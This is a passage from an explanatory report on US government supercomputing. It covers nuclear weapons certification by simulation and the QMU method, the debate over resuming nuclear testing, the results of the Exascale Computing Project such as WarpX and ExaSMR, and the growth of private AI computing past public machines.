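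NNSA may well have been right to buy El Capitan. It probably could not have rented enough secure cloud computing for its classified weapons simulations, and doing nothing would have left designers with simulations that took most of a year. But a serious comparison could have tested a more practical alternative than either, such as a smaller exascale machine plus more of the ordinary computers that the JASON study recommended in 2003. Livermore's staff knew enough to compare these options, but they also had an interest in getting the largest machine.

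NNSA managed the purchase much better once it had made the decision. GAO found that officials checked costs, progress and risks every month, and that the laboratory paid the supplier only for work it had accepted. By August 2020 the laboratory had paid $11.3 million for 10 of the 105 milestones. The main weakness was that officials did not update the program's documents as its requirements changed. NNSA generally agreed with the audit's recommendations, including that an independent team compare the options next time.

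The government's wider computing strategy included even less information about costs. The 2015 executive order that made exascale computing a national goal also required officials to report on progress every year for five years. White House science officials told GAO they did not know of any such reports from the council in charge. The new strategy the government published in 2020 contained no cost estimates or measures of success. GAO pointed out that without cost estimates, nobody could compare the plan's benefits with its costs.

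The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy replied that strategies come before budgets, and that agencies can't easily promise to spend money over several years when Congress decides their funding annually. That is fair, but agencies can estimate what a program will cost without promising the money. ECP also depended on yearly funding, yet DOE set a total cost for it in 2019, five years before it ended.

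Most of the ten agencies in the original initiative said lack of money was a problem. DOE received new money for its part, but the other agencies mostly had to rely on existing programs. From 2016 to 2020, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration put nearly $3.8 million into its share of the initiative, less than 0.2 percent of what DOE committed to exascale computing.

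## What ASCI delivered: judging weapons without test explosions

ASC Purple reached ASCI's goal of 100 teraFLOP/s in 2005. The laboratories wanted that speed to help them judge whether old weapons would still work. Larzelere explains that each year the directors of Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia give the president a statement on whether the weapons remain safe and reliable and will perform as expected. The Advanced Simulation and Computing Program now calls simulation results a "cornerstone" of the annual reports on each weapon.

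### How a simulation becomes evidence

Modern US nuclear weapons explode in two stages, called the primary and the secondary. In the primary, ordinary high explosive squeezes a plutonium core until a nuclear chain reaction starts. The energy from the primary then sets off the larger secondary. A simulation must model each process, including how the explosive burns, how metals behave under enormous pressure, how neutrons multiply and how radiation carries energy to the secondary. The code runs these models together because each process changes the conditions for the others.

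Scientists first verify a code by checking that it solves its equations correctly. They run it on simple problems whose exact answers they know, and repeat larger simulations with smaller cells. A code can pass these checks and still fail to match the real world because its equations leave something out. To find such errors, scientists have to validate the code by comparing its results with measurements.

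For whole weapons, the only such measurements come from old nuclear tests. The United States carried out 1,054 of them between 1945 and 1992, according to *Experts* (Losey, 2025). Scientists model the device as the laboratory built it, run the simulation and compare the result with the test record. But the tests had other purposes, and the records lack detail. *Quantifications of Margins and Uncertainties (QMU)*, a JASON study by Eardley, Abarbanel and colleagues (2005), reports that the instruments mostly recorded overall results, such as the yield (energy released) of each stage. Few tests examined the same function in the same type of weapon. Sandia, by contrast, can test many non-nuclear parts often enough to use ordinary statistics.

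Agreement with an old test can therefore mislead. Suppose a code makes the explosive slightly too powerful and the plutonium slightly too hard to compress. The two errors might cancel and give the right yield for the weapon as tested, but a wrong one once the explosive had aged. The older codes were especially prone to this because they relied on adjustable factors. By 2005 the laboratories understood the physics behind one of the main factors much better. Eardley and colleagues urged them to reduce the uncertainty in that factor to less than about 5 percent under all conditions.

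New experiments let scientists check parts of the physics separately. At Los Alamos, a machine called DARHT takes X-ray pictures of a mock primary while explosives squeeze it, with another metal standing in for the plutonium. Subcritical experiments in Nevada use real plutonium and high explosive but stop short of a nuclear explosion. The National Ignition Facility at Livermore fires lasers at a tiny capsule of fusion fuel to reach temperatures and pressures like those in an exploding weapon. In April 2025 it produced 8.6 megajoules of fusion energy from 2.08 megajoules of laser energy, according to Williams (2026), in *Testimony Statement of The Honorable Brandon M. Williams*. (Brandon Williams heads NNSA.)

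None of these experiments reproduces a whole weapon, so the laboratories use simulation to connect their results. They still need the experiments, which remain expensive. For fiscal 2027, Williams requested $910 million for simulation and computing, $914 million for fusion experiments and $1.5 billion for other work on assessing weapons, much of it experimental.

### Margins and uncertainties

In the years after testing ended, many outsiders saw the laboratories' research as a "giant sandbox", in the words of Eardley and colleagues. The science was good, but it was hard to tell what it implied about any particular weapon. In 2003 the heads of weapons work at Livermore and Los Alamos proposed a common method called quantification of margins and uncertainties, which Goodwin and Juzaitis set out in *National Certification Methodology for the Nuclear Weapon Stockpile*.

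The method starts with a timeline of the explosion and a list of ways each step could fail. Many steps either work or don't, and Eardley and colleagues compare them to the spark in a gasoline engine. A spark that is slightly too weak won't ignite the fuel, but once it is strong enough, extra strength makes almost no difference. Similarly, a weapon's primary has to release enough energy to set off the secondary.

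Congress asked for an outside review of the method, which became the National Research Council's *Evaluation of Quantification of Margins and Uncertainties Methodology* (2009). Its main chapter, *Use of the QMU Methodology*, defines the two quantities for the primary's output as follows:

- The margin, M, is the best estimate of the output minus the best estimate of the minimum needed.
- The uncertainty, U, is the amount by which the output might be lower than estimated, plus the amount by which the minimum might be higher.

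If M is greater than U, the weapon should work even if both estimates are wrong by the full amount allowed. The table gives an example for an imaginary weapon, using invented numbers in arbitrary units of energy.

| | When new | After aging | After more experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected output | 100 | 94 | 94 |
| Minimum needed | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Margin, M | 30 | 24 | 24 |
| Output might be lower by | 8 | 12 | 8 |
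| Minimum might be higher by | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Uncertainty, U | 12 | 16 | 12 |
| M/U | 2.5 | 1.5 | 2.0 |

Aging reduces the expected output and makes it harder to predict. The weapon still passes in the worst case, with an output of 82 against a minimum of 74, but with much less to spare. The laboratory could run experiments to reduce the uncertainty, as in the last column. It could also increase the margin, for example by more frequently replacing the gas that boosts the primary, since the tritium in it decays. The method helps managers compare the two options, and both JASON and the 2009 committee valued it for guiding spending.

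The laboratories want M/U to be well above 1 because they can't be sure that U covers every possible error. They also had not agreed on how to define U. Some uncertainties were one standard deviation and others two, and using two instead of one can halve the ratio. JASON subtracted U before calculating the margin, which lowers every ratio by 1. The ratio also depends on how errors are combined. If the two errors in the first column are independent, the usual formula gives √(8² + 4²) ≈ 8.9 instead of 12, and M/U rises from 2.5 to 3.4 without any new evidence. The ratio is therefore most useful for following one weapon over time, and much less useful for comparing different weapons.

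### Errors that the ratio can miss

A more serious problem is that U includes only the errors somebody has tried to estimate. Suppose the code for the imaginary weapon leaves out a process that lowers the output by 35 units. The weapon would then produce 65 units, less than the 70 it needs, and fail despite its M/U of 2.5.

The 2009 National Academies committee found that the codes left out some physical processes and treated others crudely. Even the best computers could not run the most detailed models with cells small enough that shrinking them further would not change the results. The laboratories estimated uncertainty mainly by varying a code's inputs and seeing how much its output changed. The committee pointed out that this often assumes an imperfect code can accurately predict the effects of such changes. The laboratories did not separately estimate the errors caused by cell size,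 so they could mistake a numerical error for a flaw in the physics models.

An error in the physics also affects every weapon of the same type. The committee illustrated this with two imaginary cases. In one, 90 percent of the weapons work and the rest have manufacturing faults, so using two weapons raises the chance that at least one works to 99 percent. In the other, the weapons are identical, and scientists are 90 percent confident that they all work. Using two doesn't help, because if one fails, so does the other. Both cases could appear in a report as "90 percent", but the second is much more worrying for a country that relies on only a few types of weapon.

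Eardley and colleagues also raised the possibility that tiny differences between two nearly identical weapons could grow during the explosion, as they do in the weather. Nobody knew how much this happened, because the United States had never tested a long series of identical weapons.

Where data are lacking, experts have to judge how large U should be. JASON suggested checking how often such experts had been wrong. From informal conversations at the laboratories, its members estimated that about 24 of nearly 1,200 tests, or 2 percent, had produced a serious surprise. Using the usual count of 1,054 tests would raise the rate to 2.3 percent. They thought their estimate probably overstated the risk for current weapons, which the laboratories had studied more carefully, and recommended that an independent historian do a proper count.

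The 2 percent figure is more reassuring about the designers of the testing era than about their successors. The older designers could learn from each surprising result before the next test. Some senior designers told JASON that younger colleagues were paying more attention to simulations and less to the old test data.

The laboratories adopted the method slowly. In 2005, JASON called it "highly promising" but unfinished, and GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2006) found that NNSA had no clear and consistent milestones for developing it. The National Research Council committee judged it "sound and valuable" in 2009, but found that the laboratories still made limited use of it in the annual assessment and had not identified all the points at which a weapon might fail. A senior manager at Sandia told the committee that quantifying uncertainty was still a goal. The directors' statements therefore depended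 heavily on older methods and experienced people's judgment for more than 15 years after the last test.

### What the laboratories used it for

The most visible results are the life extension programs, which replace a weapon's aging parts to keep it in service for decades longer. The B61-12 bomb replaced all but one of the existing versions of the B61, which entered service about 50 years earlier. Los Alamos used its codes to combine the versions and design the new bomb without a nuclear test. Sandia simulated how the bomb would behave on the F-35 fighter before the aircraft was available, and later flight tests agreed with the simulations. That agreement is strong evidence for Sandia's codes, but we can't learn much from it about the nuclear explosion, which involves different physics.

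Energy Secretary Chris Wright told senators that NNSA finished producing the B61-12 in 2025 (Senate Armed Services Committee, *To Receive Testimony on the Department of Energy*, 2026). NNSA completed an upgrade of the W88 submarine warhead in December 2025. The next major program, the W80-4, modernizes a cruise missile warhead from 1982. Its designers have used simulations to predict how new explosive formulations will perform and checked those predictions with experiments. Williams expects the first complete warhead in 2027.

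The laboratories also found that plutonium ages more slowly than many people had feared. Decay damages plutonium's crystal structure and fills it with helium, which could change the metal's density or strength. Scientists sped up aging in samples by adding a faster-decaying form of plutonium and measured the changes. They used simulations to estimate how much a small change in each property would alter a weapon's yield. JASON reviewed this work in 2006 and concluded that the plutonium in most types of primary would last at least a century.

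This finding weakened one of the original arguments for ASCI's deadline, though other materials also age and the experienced designers were still retiring. The methods are most convincing in cases like this one, where the scientists could measure the aged material directly and the changes were small enough that they did not have to extrapolate far from tested weapons.

El Capitan has done classified weapons work since 2025. The program's managers had planned to use it for routine sets of detailed three-dimensional simulations. In 2026, Williams called it the center of a computing program "essential for designing and certifying the nuclear stockpile". The weapons results are classified, so outsiders know that the machine is fast but not how much it has reduced uncertainty about any weapon.

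The public record shows that officials trusted the simulations enough to approve rebuilt weapons. It can't show that the weapons would work, because nobody has exploded one. Most of the evidence comes from the laboratories that designed the weapons, wrote the codes and receive the money for both. JASON and the National Academies saw classified material and didn't simply endorse what the laboratories told them. Their reviews are the best reason for outsiders to have some confidence in the method, but the reviewers had to rely on the laboratories for most of their information.

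### New designs and faithful copies

Simulation is least reliable for weapons that differ from anything the United States has tested. The 2009 committee knew of no clear way to measure how similar a new design was to tested ones, or to tell whether the code's errors would be similar too. This mattered for the Reliable Replacement Warhead, a new design that Congress was then considering. Its designers started from tested weapons and increased the primary's output to create a larger margin. The committee thought such a warhead could in principle do without a nuclear test if it was close enough to tested designs, but it asked the laboratories to justify the judgment that a design was close enough.

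The warhead never went into production, but the question has become more important. Williams told Congress that NNSA would no longer be "defined solely as a scientific stewardship organization" and would focus on producing weapons. One of its new teams aims to demonstrate novel weapon systems within two years. Some of these may use familiar nuclear parts in new casings, which the codes could assess fairly reliably, but a new primary would be much harder to assess.

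Other critics held that the government needed neither nuclear tests nor such an ambitious simulation program. They argued that it could inspect the weapons regularly and rebuild any aging part exactly as before, which would keep every weapon close to a design that had worked. By 2005, according to Eardley and colleagues, supporters of this approach had become much quieter because the laboratories clearly could not make everything to the original specifications, partly for environmental reasons.

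The government had contributed to that problem by letting factories close and skills disappear. In November 2026, NNSA's *U.S. Restores Key Nuclear Weapons Manufacturing Capability After 20 Years* (2026) announced that the country could again produce a specialized weapons material. The critics can fairly say that lost processes are recoverable, and that spending more on factories in the 1990s might have reduced the need for simulation. But even careful copies differ slightly from the originals, and inspection alone can only find the differences. Somebody then has to decide whether they matter, and simulation and experiments can help.

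The critics have a stronger case about optional changes. The B61-12 combined several versions of a bomb, and the W80-4 had to fit a new missile. These programs had military, safety or manufacturing benefits, but they also created new questions to answer with the codes. A government that wanted only to preserve its existing weapons could have managed with less simulation.

### The dispute over testing in 2025 and 2026

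A third group had always believed that the country would eventually have to test again. Robert O'Brien, a national security adviser in President Trump's first term, argued in 2024 that the United States should test new weapons in the real world, "not just by using computer models". *No Need to Test, Says NNSA Nominee* (Liang, 2025) reports that the officials closest to the program disagreed. Marvin Adams, who ran NNSA's weapons programs under President Biden, was confident on technical grounds that subcritical experiments and the rest of the stewardship program could supply the necessary information. Williams, the NNSA nominee, told senators at his confirmation hearing in April 2025 that he "would not advise testing".

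President Trump's order that October to test "on an equal basis" with other countries reopened the question. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth defended testing as a responsible way to make sure the weapons worked. Wright said two days later that the planned tests were "non-critical explosions" that would check the other parts of a weapon without a nuclear explosion. But in March 2026 the State Department's top arms control official would not rule out full underground tests, according to *Nominee to head US nuclear forces sees no need for warhead tests* (Navy Times, 2026). The nominee backed the latest annual certification.

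At a Senate hearing that May, Senator Jack Reed said that the head of NNSA and the laboratory directors had certified for 25 consecutive years that there was no technical need to test. Wright agreed that the laboratories had again found the weapons reliable. The Russian news agency TASS quoted him as adding that the president might want a nuclear test for "other reasons".

The main other reason was China's suspected nuclear testing. Williams told Axios, in *China's nuke tests "are not small," NNSA boss says* (2026), that China appeared to be secretly testing weapons with yields of hundreds of tons, which Beijing denies. Salem (2026) reports in *Yeaw ties nuclear testing concerns to arms control, modernization* that in August another State Department official cited the suspected tests as grounds for preparing to resume US testing. Better simulations can't answer this argument, because it is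 about how the United States should respond to a rival's tests, regardless of whether US weapons work.

These officials could have made a better technical argument for testing. If a hidden error in the physics would make every weapon of one type fail, a single successful explosion would be strong evidence against such an error. But it would be much weaker evidence about the other types, or about how much margin the weapon had. Eardley and colleagues thought the test record would remain too small for confident statistics even if testing resumed. NNSA would need 24 to 36 months to prepare a full underground test but only six to ten for a simple one, according to ExchangeMonitor (2025). The simple test would probably have fewer instruments, so scientists might learn little from it.

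Testing could also reduce the United States' lead. It has more data from past tests than other countries, and very good computers and experiments. Senator Jacky Rosen of Nevada, where any underground test would almost certainly be held, argued that China and Russia would probably follow an American test and learn more from their own. This is a good reason for restraint if those countries are not already testing. If China is already testing, as Williams claims, US restraint protects less of that lead, though a US test could still encourage China to conduct larger ones.

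On September 30, with the US moratorium still in place, NNSA set off chemical explosives underground in Nevada to improve its ability to detect other countries' low-yield nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026).

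## What the Exascale Computing Project delivered

ASCI developed its codes mainly to help three laboratories assess nuclear weapons. ECP had to satisfy ten DOE program offices, whose interests ranged from wind farms to exploding stars. It narrowed about 150 proposals for scientific codes to 25, roughly one per field. Only DOE laboratories could lead the teams, though university and company scientists could join them. Kothe says that ECP had no "killer app" and had to spread its resources thinly.

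ECP called these codes applications. Diachin later counted 24 of them, although the project's targets still covered 25. Six co-design centers wrote components that several codes could share, for example to track large numbers of particles or to divide space into cells of different sizes. According to Heroux, about 250 people worked on some 70 libraries and tools. Another group of engineers at DOE's computing centers adapted codes to the new machines and tracked down faults in the suppliers' software.

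### Targets and final scores

DOE judged ECP by four key performance parameters and fixed the pass marks in advance.

| What DOE measured | Needed to pass | February 2024 | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codes that improved at least 50-fold on a chosen problem | 6 of 11 | 9 | 10 |
| Codes that could run a chosen problem for the first time | 5 of 10 for science and energy, 2 of 4 for NNSA | 7 and 3 | 9 and 3 |
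| Points for software that other teams had put to use | 34 of 68 | 55 | 63.5 |
| Milestones that companies met under PathForward | 214 of 267 | 267 | 267 |

The February figures come from Diachin and the final ones from Kothe. The tenth code in the first row passed by April 2024. In all, 19 of the 21 codes outside NNSA met their targets, three more than in February.

A code could show a 50-fold gain only if an earlier version existed to compare it with. Some codes were new, or attempted something their predecessors had never done, so ECP judged them on whether they could run a demanding problem while making efficient use of the machine. Diachin (2023), in *DOE Exascale Computing Project Update for the September ASCAC Meeting*, describes how hard it was to define "efficient use". ECP's leaders left some of this to the judgment of outside reviewers.

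ECP's targets were low, since nearly half the codes could have failed without the project failing. That was reasonable for work on computers nobody had built yet, but it means ECP succeeded by a wide margin partly because its targets were cautious.

In September 2023, two of the 11 codes in the first row, NWChemEx (chemistry) and QMCPACK (materials), were still unfinished. ECP's leaders rated each unfinished code's chances on a scale from "near certainty" to "would take a miracle". QMCPACK got the second-worst rating, "unlikely", because of bugs in a compiler, the software that translates a program into instructions for a particular chip. One of the two codes was eventually finished.

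### How WarpX scored 500

Each code in the first row had its own figure of merit. WarpX, which simulates particle accelerators, is a useful example because its developers published their scores along the way. The code follows charged particles through electric and magnetic fields, which it stores on a grid of cells. At every step it moves the particles and updates the fields. Fedeli, Huebl and colleagues (2022), in *Pushing the Frontier in the Design of Laser-Based Electron Accelerators*, give the formula:

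Figure of merit = (0.1 × cells + 0.9 × particles) ÷ (seconds per step × fraction of the machine used)

The weights reflect how the work split between cells and particles when the team began measuring. Dividing by the fraction of the machine used converts the result of a run on part of the machine into an estimate for all of it.

In July 2022 the team ran a test with about 6.9 trillion cells and 14 trillion particles on 91 percent of Frontier. The formula's numerator comes to about 13.3 trillion, so the published score of 11 trillion implies that each step took about 1.3 seconds. That score is 500 times the 22 billion that an older code, Warp, had scored on Cori, a supercomputer at Berkeley.

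Both the hardware and the software had changed. *Porting WarpX to GPU-accelerated platforms* (2021) gives the early scores, and Fedeli and colleagues give the later ones. With both sets, readers can roughly separate the effect of the hardware from that of the software.

| Change | Score before (trillions) | Score after (trillions) | Gain | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New code on the same machine, Cori | 0.022 | 0.10 | 4.5 | Software |
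| Move to Summit, 2019 | 0.10 | 0.78 | 7.8 | Hardware |
| Tuning on Summit, 2019 to 2022 | 0.78 | 3.4 | 4.4 | Software |
| Move to Frontier, 2022 | 3.4 | 11 | 3.2 | Hardware |

The two software gains multiply to about 20 and the two hardware gains to about 25, but the two kinds of gain aren't fully separate. Warp ran only on general-purpose processors, according to the Exascale Computing Project's *ECP's WarpX Team Successfully Models Promising Laser Plasma Accelerator Technology* (2022). Most of the speed of Summit and Frontier comes from GPUs, so the faster machines would have done little for Warp without the rewrite.

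Much of the tuning concerned memory. The programmers had the code regularly sort the particles so that those close together in space were also close in memory, which reduced the time the GPUs spent fetching data. They also stored less data about each particle so that a larger problem would fit on the machine. In mid-2020, fitting in more cells raised the score from 1.4 trillion to 2.5 trillion by itself.

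The official score understates what users gained from mesh refinement, one of the team's main achievements. Its formula measures how quickly WarpX updates cells and particles, so it doesn't count the benefit of avoiding unnecessary updates. Mesh refinement avoids them by using small cells only where and when the physics requires them. In one comparison, this made the simulation 1.5 to 4 times faster once the finest cells were no longer needed.

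Even after this work, WarpX ran at 43 petaFLOP/s on Frontier, about 3 percent of the GPUs' peak speed, which is normal for this kind of code.

### Gains in the other codes

Before any exascale machine existed, reviewers assessed each code's progress. The Exascale Computing Project's *Map Applications to Target Exascale Architecture* (2022) reports their results, which the table compares with the final gains.

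| Code | Subject | Gain by fiscal 2020 | Final gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| EQSIM | Earthquakes | 189 | 3,467 |
| WarpX | Particle accelerators | 114 | 500 |
| CANDLE | AI models for cancer research | 82 | 493 |
| EXAALT | Atoms in materials | 350 | 398 |
| E3SM-MMF | Climate and clouds | 73 | probably 334 |
| ExaSky | Structure of the universe | 72 | 271 |
| LatticeQCD | Quarks and gluons | 22 | probably 74 |
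| ExaSMR | Nuclear reactors | 47 | 70 |

A ninth code, WDMApp, simulates the plasma in a fusion reactor. It had gained 150-fold by September 2023 and probably finished at 301.

By 2020, six of the codes in the table had already passed 50, as had NWChemEx, with a score of 79, so a 50-fold gain didn't require an exascale computer. For the official test, however, each team had to run its chosen problem on an exascale computer, which could be harder than gaining speed. The NWChemEx team was still working on this three years later. EXAALT passed easily, but moving to Frontier added little to its score, which was already 350.

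The hardware's 50-fold increase in peak speed explains only part of EQSIM's gain, leaving a factor of roughly 70 for better software and other changes.

The scores are a poor way to compare codes. ECP's leaders recognized that a well-tuned code had less room to improve than a neglected one, so the formula penalized teams that had done good work before the project began. This may help explain LatticeQCD's modest gain, since the IBM design that led to BlueGene/L was already intended for particle physics.

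The figures of merit also differed in how closely they tracked what scientists want. CANDLE's was the number of AI models it could train in an hour, according to Kothe, Diachin and Hart (2022), in *ECP Update*. That number does not measure how good the models are.

The Exascale Computing Project's *ECP Application Development Summaries* (2024) reports that the climate code E3SM-MMF went from simulating 0.011 years per day to five. A 30-year simulation would have taken about seven and a half years at the old speed and takes six days at the new one. This is a 450-fold gain, so it must start from a different baseline than the official score. Part of the improvement came from a shortcut. Simulating the whole atmosphere at one kilometer would still take too long, so the code divides it into boxes 25 kilometers wide and runs a small cloud model with one-kilometer cells inside each.

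### From a simulated accelerator to a real one

Conventional particle accelerators can be many kilometers long. WarpX's developers work on a much smaller kind, in which a very short laser pulse passes through gas, strips electrons from the atoms and pushes the electrons aside. This leaves a bubble with an electric field of around 100 billion volts per meter. Electrons caught in the bubble can reach the same energies in a few centimeters as they would in many meters of a conventional machine.

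The difficulty is getting enough electrons into the bubble at the same moment. If they enter at different times, they come out with different energies and the beam is less useful. Fedeli and colleagues proposed placing a solid target behind the gas. The laser turns the solid's surface into a plasma that reflects light like a mirror, and the reflection pulls out a dense bunch of electrons. The reflected pulse then travels back through the gas and accelerates the electrons. In the simulations, this increased the charge in each bunch almost a hundredfold while keeping the spread of energies below 10 percent.

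The team won the 2022 Gordon Bell Prize, the most prestigious award in supercomputing. Researchers in France later tested the idea with a real laser, and the Exascale Computing Project's *Exascale Modeling of Advanced Particle Accelerators with WarpX* reports that their proof-of-concept experiment validated the predictions. This is some of the best evidence that ECP led to new science, because the simulation came first and the experiment could have contradicted it. The developers hope such beams will help researchers study a fast form of radiotherapy that may spare healthy tissue, but the work is still far from treating patients.

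The discovery may not have needed an exascale machine. The team ran its simulations on Frontier, Summit and Japan's Fugaku, and only Frontier reaches one exaFLOP/s on Linpack. Exascale computing probably matters more for WarpX's original purpose, designing a particle collider from a long chain of plasma accelerators. The code can now simulate up to 20 consecutive stages, but a high-energy collider would need tens to hundreds, and its designers would have to repeat the simulation many times.

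Other researchers use WarpX for work that doesn't need the largest computers. TAE Technologies, a fusion company, adopted it and is adding new physics. *Application of mesh refinement to relativistic magnetic reconnection* (2024) used WarpX to study how magnetic fields break and rejoin in very energetic plasma, with computing time on Summit and Perlmutter, a smaller machine at Berkeley.

### Simulating a reactor core

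ExaSMR simulates small modular reactors and other new designs. It combines a calculation of how neutrons cause fission in the fuel with one of how the coolant carries away the heat. Fission heats the coolant, and the coolant's temperature and density in turn change how neutrons behave.

The code simulates the neutrons by following a huge number of random paths through the core and counting what happens. The random error shrinks with the square root of the number of paths, so a result ten times as precise requires a hundred times as many paths. The older program followed each neutron separately from start to finish, which works badly on a GPU because different neutrons need different calculations at any moment. The team reorganized the work by event so that the GPU could group all the neutrons about to do the same thing and process them together.

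On Frontier, the neutron calculation reached 1.1 billion particles per second, 113 times its original rate. The coolant calculation became about 400 times as fast. ExaSMR's largest run followed more than a trillion neutrons and divided the coolant into more than a billion regions. It was a finalist for the 2023 Gordon Bell Prize.

Steven Hamilton of Oak Ridge, who led the team, says such simulations could spare reactor designers some of the very expensive experiments used to justify their choice of fuel. ECP describes the time saved as a cut from years to months. By 2024, though, private companies were only considering whether to use the results in design. They would still need some measurements to check the code for a new type of reactor.

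### Machine learning inside ECP

CANDLE, which focused only on cancer, was the one large AI effort among the applications. It trained neural networks to predict how tumors respond to drugs, to study a group of proteins involved in about 30 percent of cancers, and to find patterns in millions of patient records.

The models that EXAALT used were much closer to domain-restricted AI. To simulate a metal, a program needs the force on every atom at every step. Quantum calculations give accurate forces but are too slow for large groups of atoms. Researchers therefore run many small quantum calculations, train a model to reproduce the forces, and use the model in the larger simulation. Such a model predicts only the forces between certain atoms. Its makers can test it by comparing its predictions with new quantum calculations, which is a much more direct check than anyone has for a general-purpose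 model.

EXAALT was one of the four teams that shared $1.8 million in late ECP funding for machine learning. It studied tungsten for the inner wall of ITER, the international fusion reactor under construction in France. Engineers had proposed adding zirconium carbide to the tungsten, but the simulations showed that helium from the fusion reaction made the material porous, which removed the benefit. The work took four days on the exascale computer Frontier and would have taken more than six months on a machine a fiftieth as fast.

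The same team built an automated system that trained accurate models of two tungsten alloys in a day on Perlmutter, work that had previously taken weeks. The other three teams worked on predicting the forces on wind turbine blades, warning of sudden losses of control in fusion plasma, and adjusting the cloud settings in a climate model.

### Speed and discovery

ECP's teams helped choose both the problems and the formulas that would measure their success. Outside experts reviewed the evidence, so it is unlikely that a team simply invented a good score. But the reviewers checked whether a code had done what its team promised, not whether the result taught anyone something new. *The Scientific Impact of the Exascale Computing Project*, the introduction to a journal's special issue on early results, acknowledges that the final test of ECP's success will be the advances it made possible.

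A few results besides the French laser experiment had outside checks. A set of codes called ExaAM predicted the strength of a 3D-printed metal part that the National Institute of Standards and Technology uses as a benchmark. ExaSGD, which plans how to keep a power grid running after several failures at once, found a response in 16 minutes, compared with an industry standard of 30, though grid operators would still have to carry it out.

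Other claims are much weaker. In a leaflet, the Exascale Computing Project claims a reduction of up to 12-fold in the time needed to design a drug, from as much as ten years to well under one, but it doesn't name any drug. Many of the remaining achievements are "largest ever" simulations, which can be valuable but aren't necessarily more accurate than smaller ones.

ECP also had little time to produce scientific discoveries, which were always likely to come later. Its teams did not all have access to the whole of Frontier until April 2023, less than a year before the technical work ended, and they spent much of that time meeting their targets. By May 2024, former members of ECP were leading or co-leading 11 projects that had won large amounts of computing time at Oak Ridge in an open competition. That is a better sign of lasting scientific value than the official scores, because these researchers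 had to persuade reviewers that their questions were worth the computing time.

### Software and trained people

ECP's shared software may prove more useful than any single application. A scientific code can depend on dozens of other packages, each of which works only with certain versions of the rest. Installing them by hand on a new supercomputer can take weeks. Spack, a project led from Livermore, finds compatible versions and builds them automatically. The Extreme-scale Scientific Software Stack (E4S) is a collection of more than 100 packages that its maintainers test together and release every three months.

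To earn points toward the software target, a team had to show that someone else had put its work to lasting use. Most products needed four examples, and the evidence could include letters from users and pictures of a program's output. This rewarded teams for writing software that others wanted, although a letter written in 2023 can't prove that the software will still be in use in 2030.

There is good evidence that organizations outside ECP used its work. The Department of Defense installed E4S on five systems, and the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration used it to run one of its climate models on a commercial cloud for the first time. Mike Townsley of ExxonMobil said that ECP had made the company's own investment in GPUs less risky by showing that they were productive across many sciences.

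The software also reduced DOE's dependence on particular chip makers. AMD, Intel and NVIDIA each have a preferred way of programming GPUs, and rewriting a large code for all three would be very expensive. Tools such as Kokkos and RAJA let programmers write a calculation once and compile it for different chips. By May 2024, 13 application teams had their codes fully running on Aurora's Intel GPUs as well as Frontier's AMD ones.

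More than 1,000 researchers learned to program GPUs through ECP. Kothe points out that the project lasted long enough for students to finish their degrees and for young researchers to become leaders in the field. Some of them have probably since moved to private companies, which helps the economy but leaves DOE with fewer people to maintain the software.

### Paying for upkeep after 2024

Scientific software needs constant repair because chips, compilers and operating systems keep changing. ECP's leaders wanted steady funding for this work, like NNSA's funding for its weapons codes. In September 2020, more than three years before ECP's technical work ended, a DOE advisory panel recommended a permanent program to look after shared software. Heroux notes that the 2022 CHIPS and Science Act also mentioned the need to sustain what ECP had built.

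DOE never set up a single successor. Kothe said in October 2025 that the project had finished "with no formal next phase". Diachin lists the lack of a coordinated plan among ECP's lessons, because it distracted the teams and caused them to lose key people. Andreas Kronfeld, a physicist at Fermilab, had told the Exascale Computing Project (2023) that researchers would need some sort of successor to get the most out of the new machines.

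By May 2024, about half of the application teams had secured funding to replace at least 50 percent of what they had received from ECP. This money came from many sources, usually for narrower work. Many teams had dispersed. WarpX was among the luckier teams. *From Compact Plasma Particle Sources to Advanced Accelerators with Modeling at Exascale* (Huebl, Lehe and colleagues, 2023) describes a new DOE-funded group that would develop WarpX alongside other accelerator codes. EXAALT relied on a laboratory's own research budget.

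DOE funded the shared libraries and tools through a group of organizations called the Consortium for the Advancement of Scientific Software. One member supports Spack and E4S, while others look after programming tools or train staff. The libraries and tools kept more of ECP's structure than the applications did. Kothe thought that both the consortium and the High Performance Software Foundation, a newer effort from outside the project, had promise, but he would have preferred one organization with links to everyone in the field.

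ASCI never faced this problem to the same degree, because NNSA has to assess its weapons every year and letting the codes decay would affect that work. If a climate or reactor code falls out of use, the damage is slower and harder to see, and no single office is accountable for it.

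## How AI companies overtook public computing, and what the Genesis Mission does about it

While DOE was preparing for exascale, private companies began building much larger computers for AI. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, collected data on 500 AI supercomputers for *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025). In 2019 companies owned less than 40 percent of the computing power in the dataset. By 2025 they owned about 80 percent, while governments and universities owned less than 20 percent.

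These shares are rough because the dataset covers only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputing. Companies announce their large computers less often than governments do, so the true private share is probably higher.

Public computers kept getting faster, but companies increased their spending far more quickly than the government did. Pilz and colleagues found that the hardware cost of the leading AI supercomputer doubled every year. At that rate, the cost rises 64-fold in six years, while El Capitan cost 3.5 times as much as Sierra, which arrived six years earlier. Private growth has since continued, with Epoch AI estimating in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had doubled about every nine months since 2024.

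Electrical power is a simple way to compare the size of these systems. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the computing equipment at Colossus 2, the data center Elon Musk's xAI built in Memphis, could draw 946 megawatts. Frontier draws 24.6 megawatts, about one thirty-eighth as much, and DOE's three exascale machines together draw 93 megawatts. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because Frontier's comes from a benchmark run and Colossus 2's is an estimate of capacity. But newer chips do more arithmetic per watt, so the gap in AI computing is probably even wider than the gap in power.

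### Comparing speeds at different precisions

Comparing the machines by FLOP/s is harder, because AI companies usually quote speeds for much shorter numbers than the 64-bit ones in the Linpack test. A 64-bit number has about 16 significant digits and a 16-bit number has about three. The 4-bit format on the newest AI chips can represent only 15 values: 0, ±0.5, ±1, ±1.5, ±2, ±3, ±4 and ±6. Software gives each small group of these numbers a shared scale factor so that the group can cover a useful range.

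Multiplying short numbers takes much less work than multiplying long ones. By hand, long multiplication of two 16-digit numbers requires 256 single-digit products, while two three-digit numbers require nine. The circuits on a chip follow roughly the same rule, so a designer can fit many more low-precision multipliers into the same area. The chip also fetches fewer bits from memory for each number.

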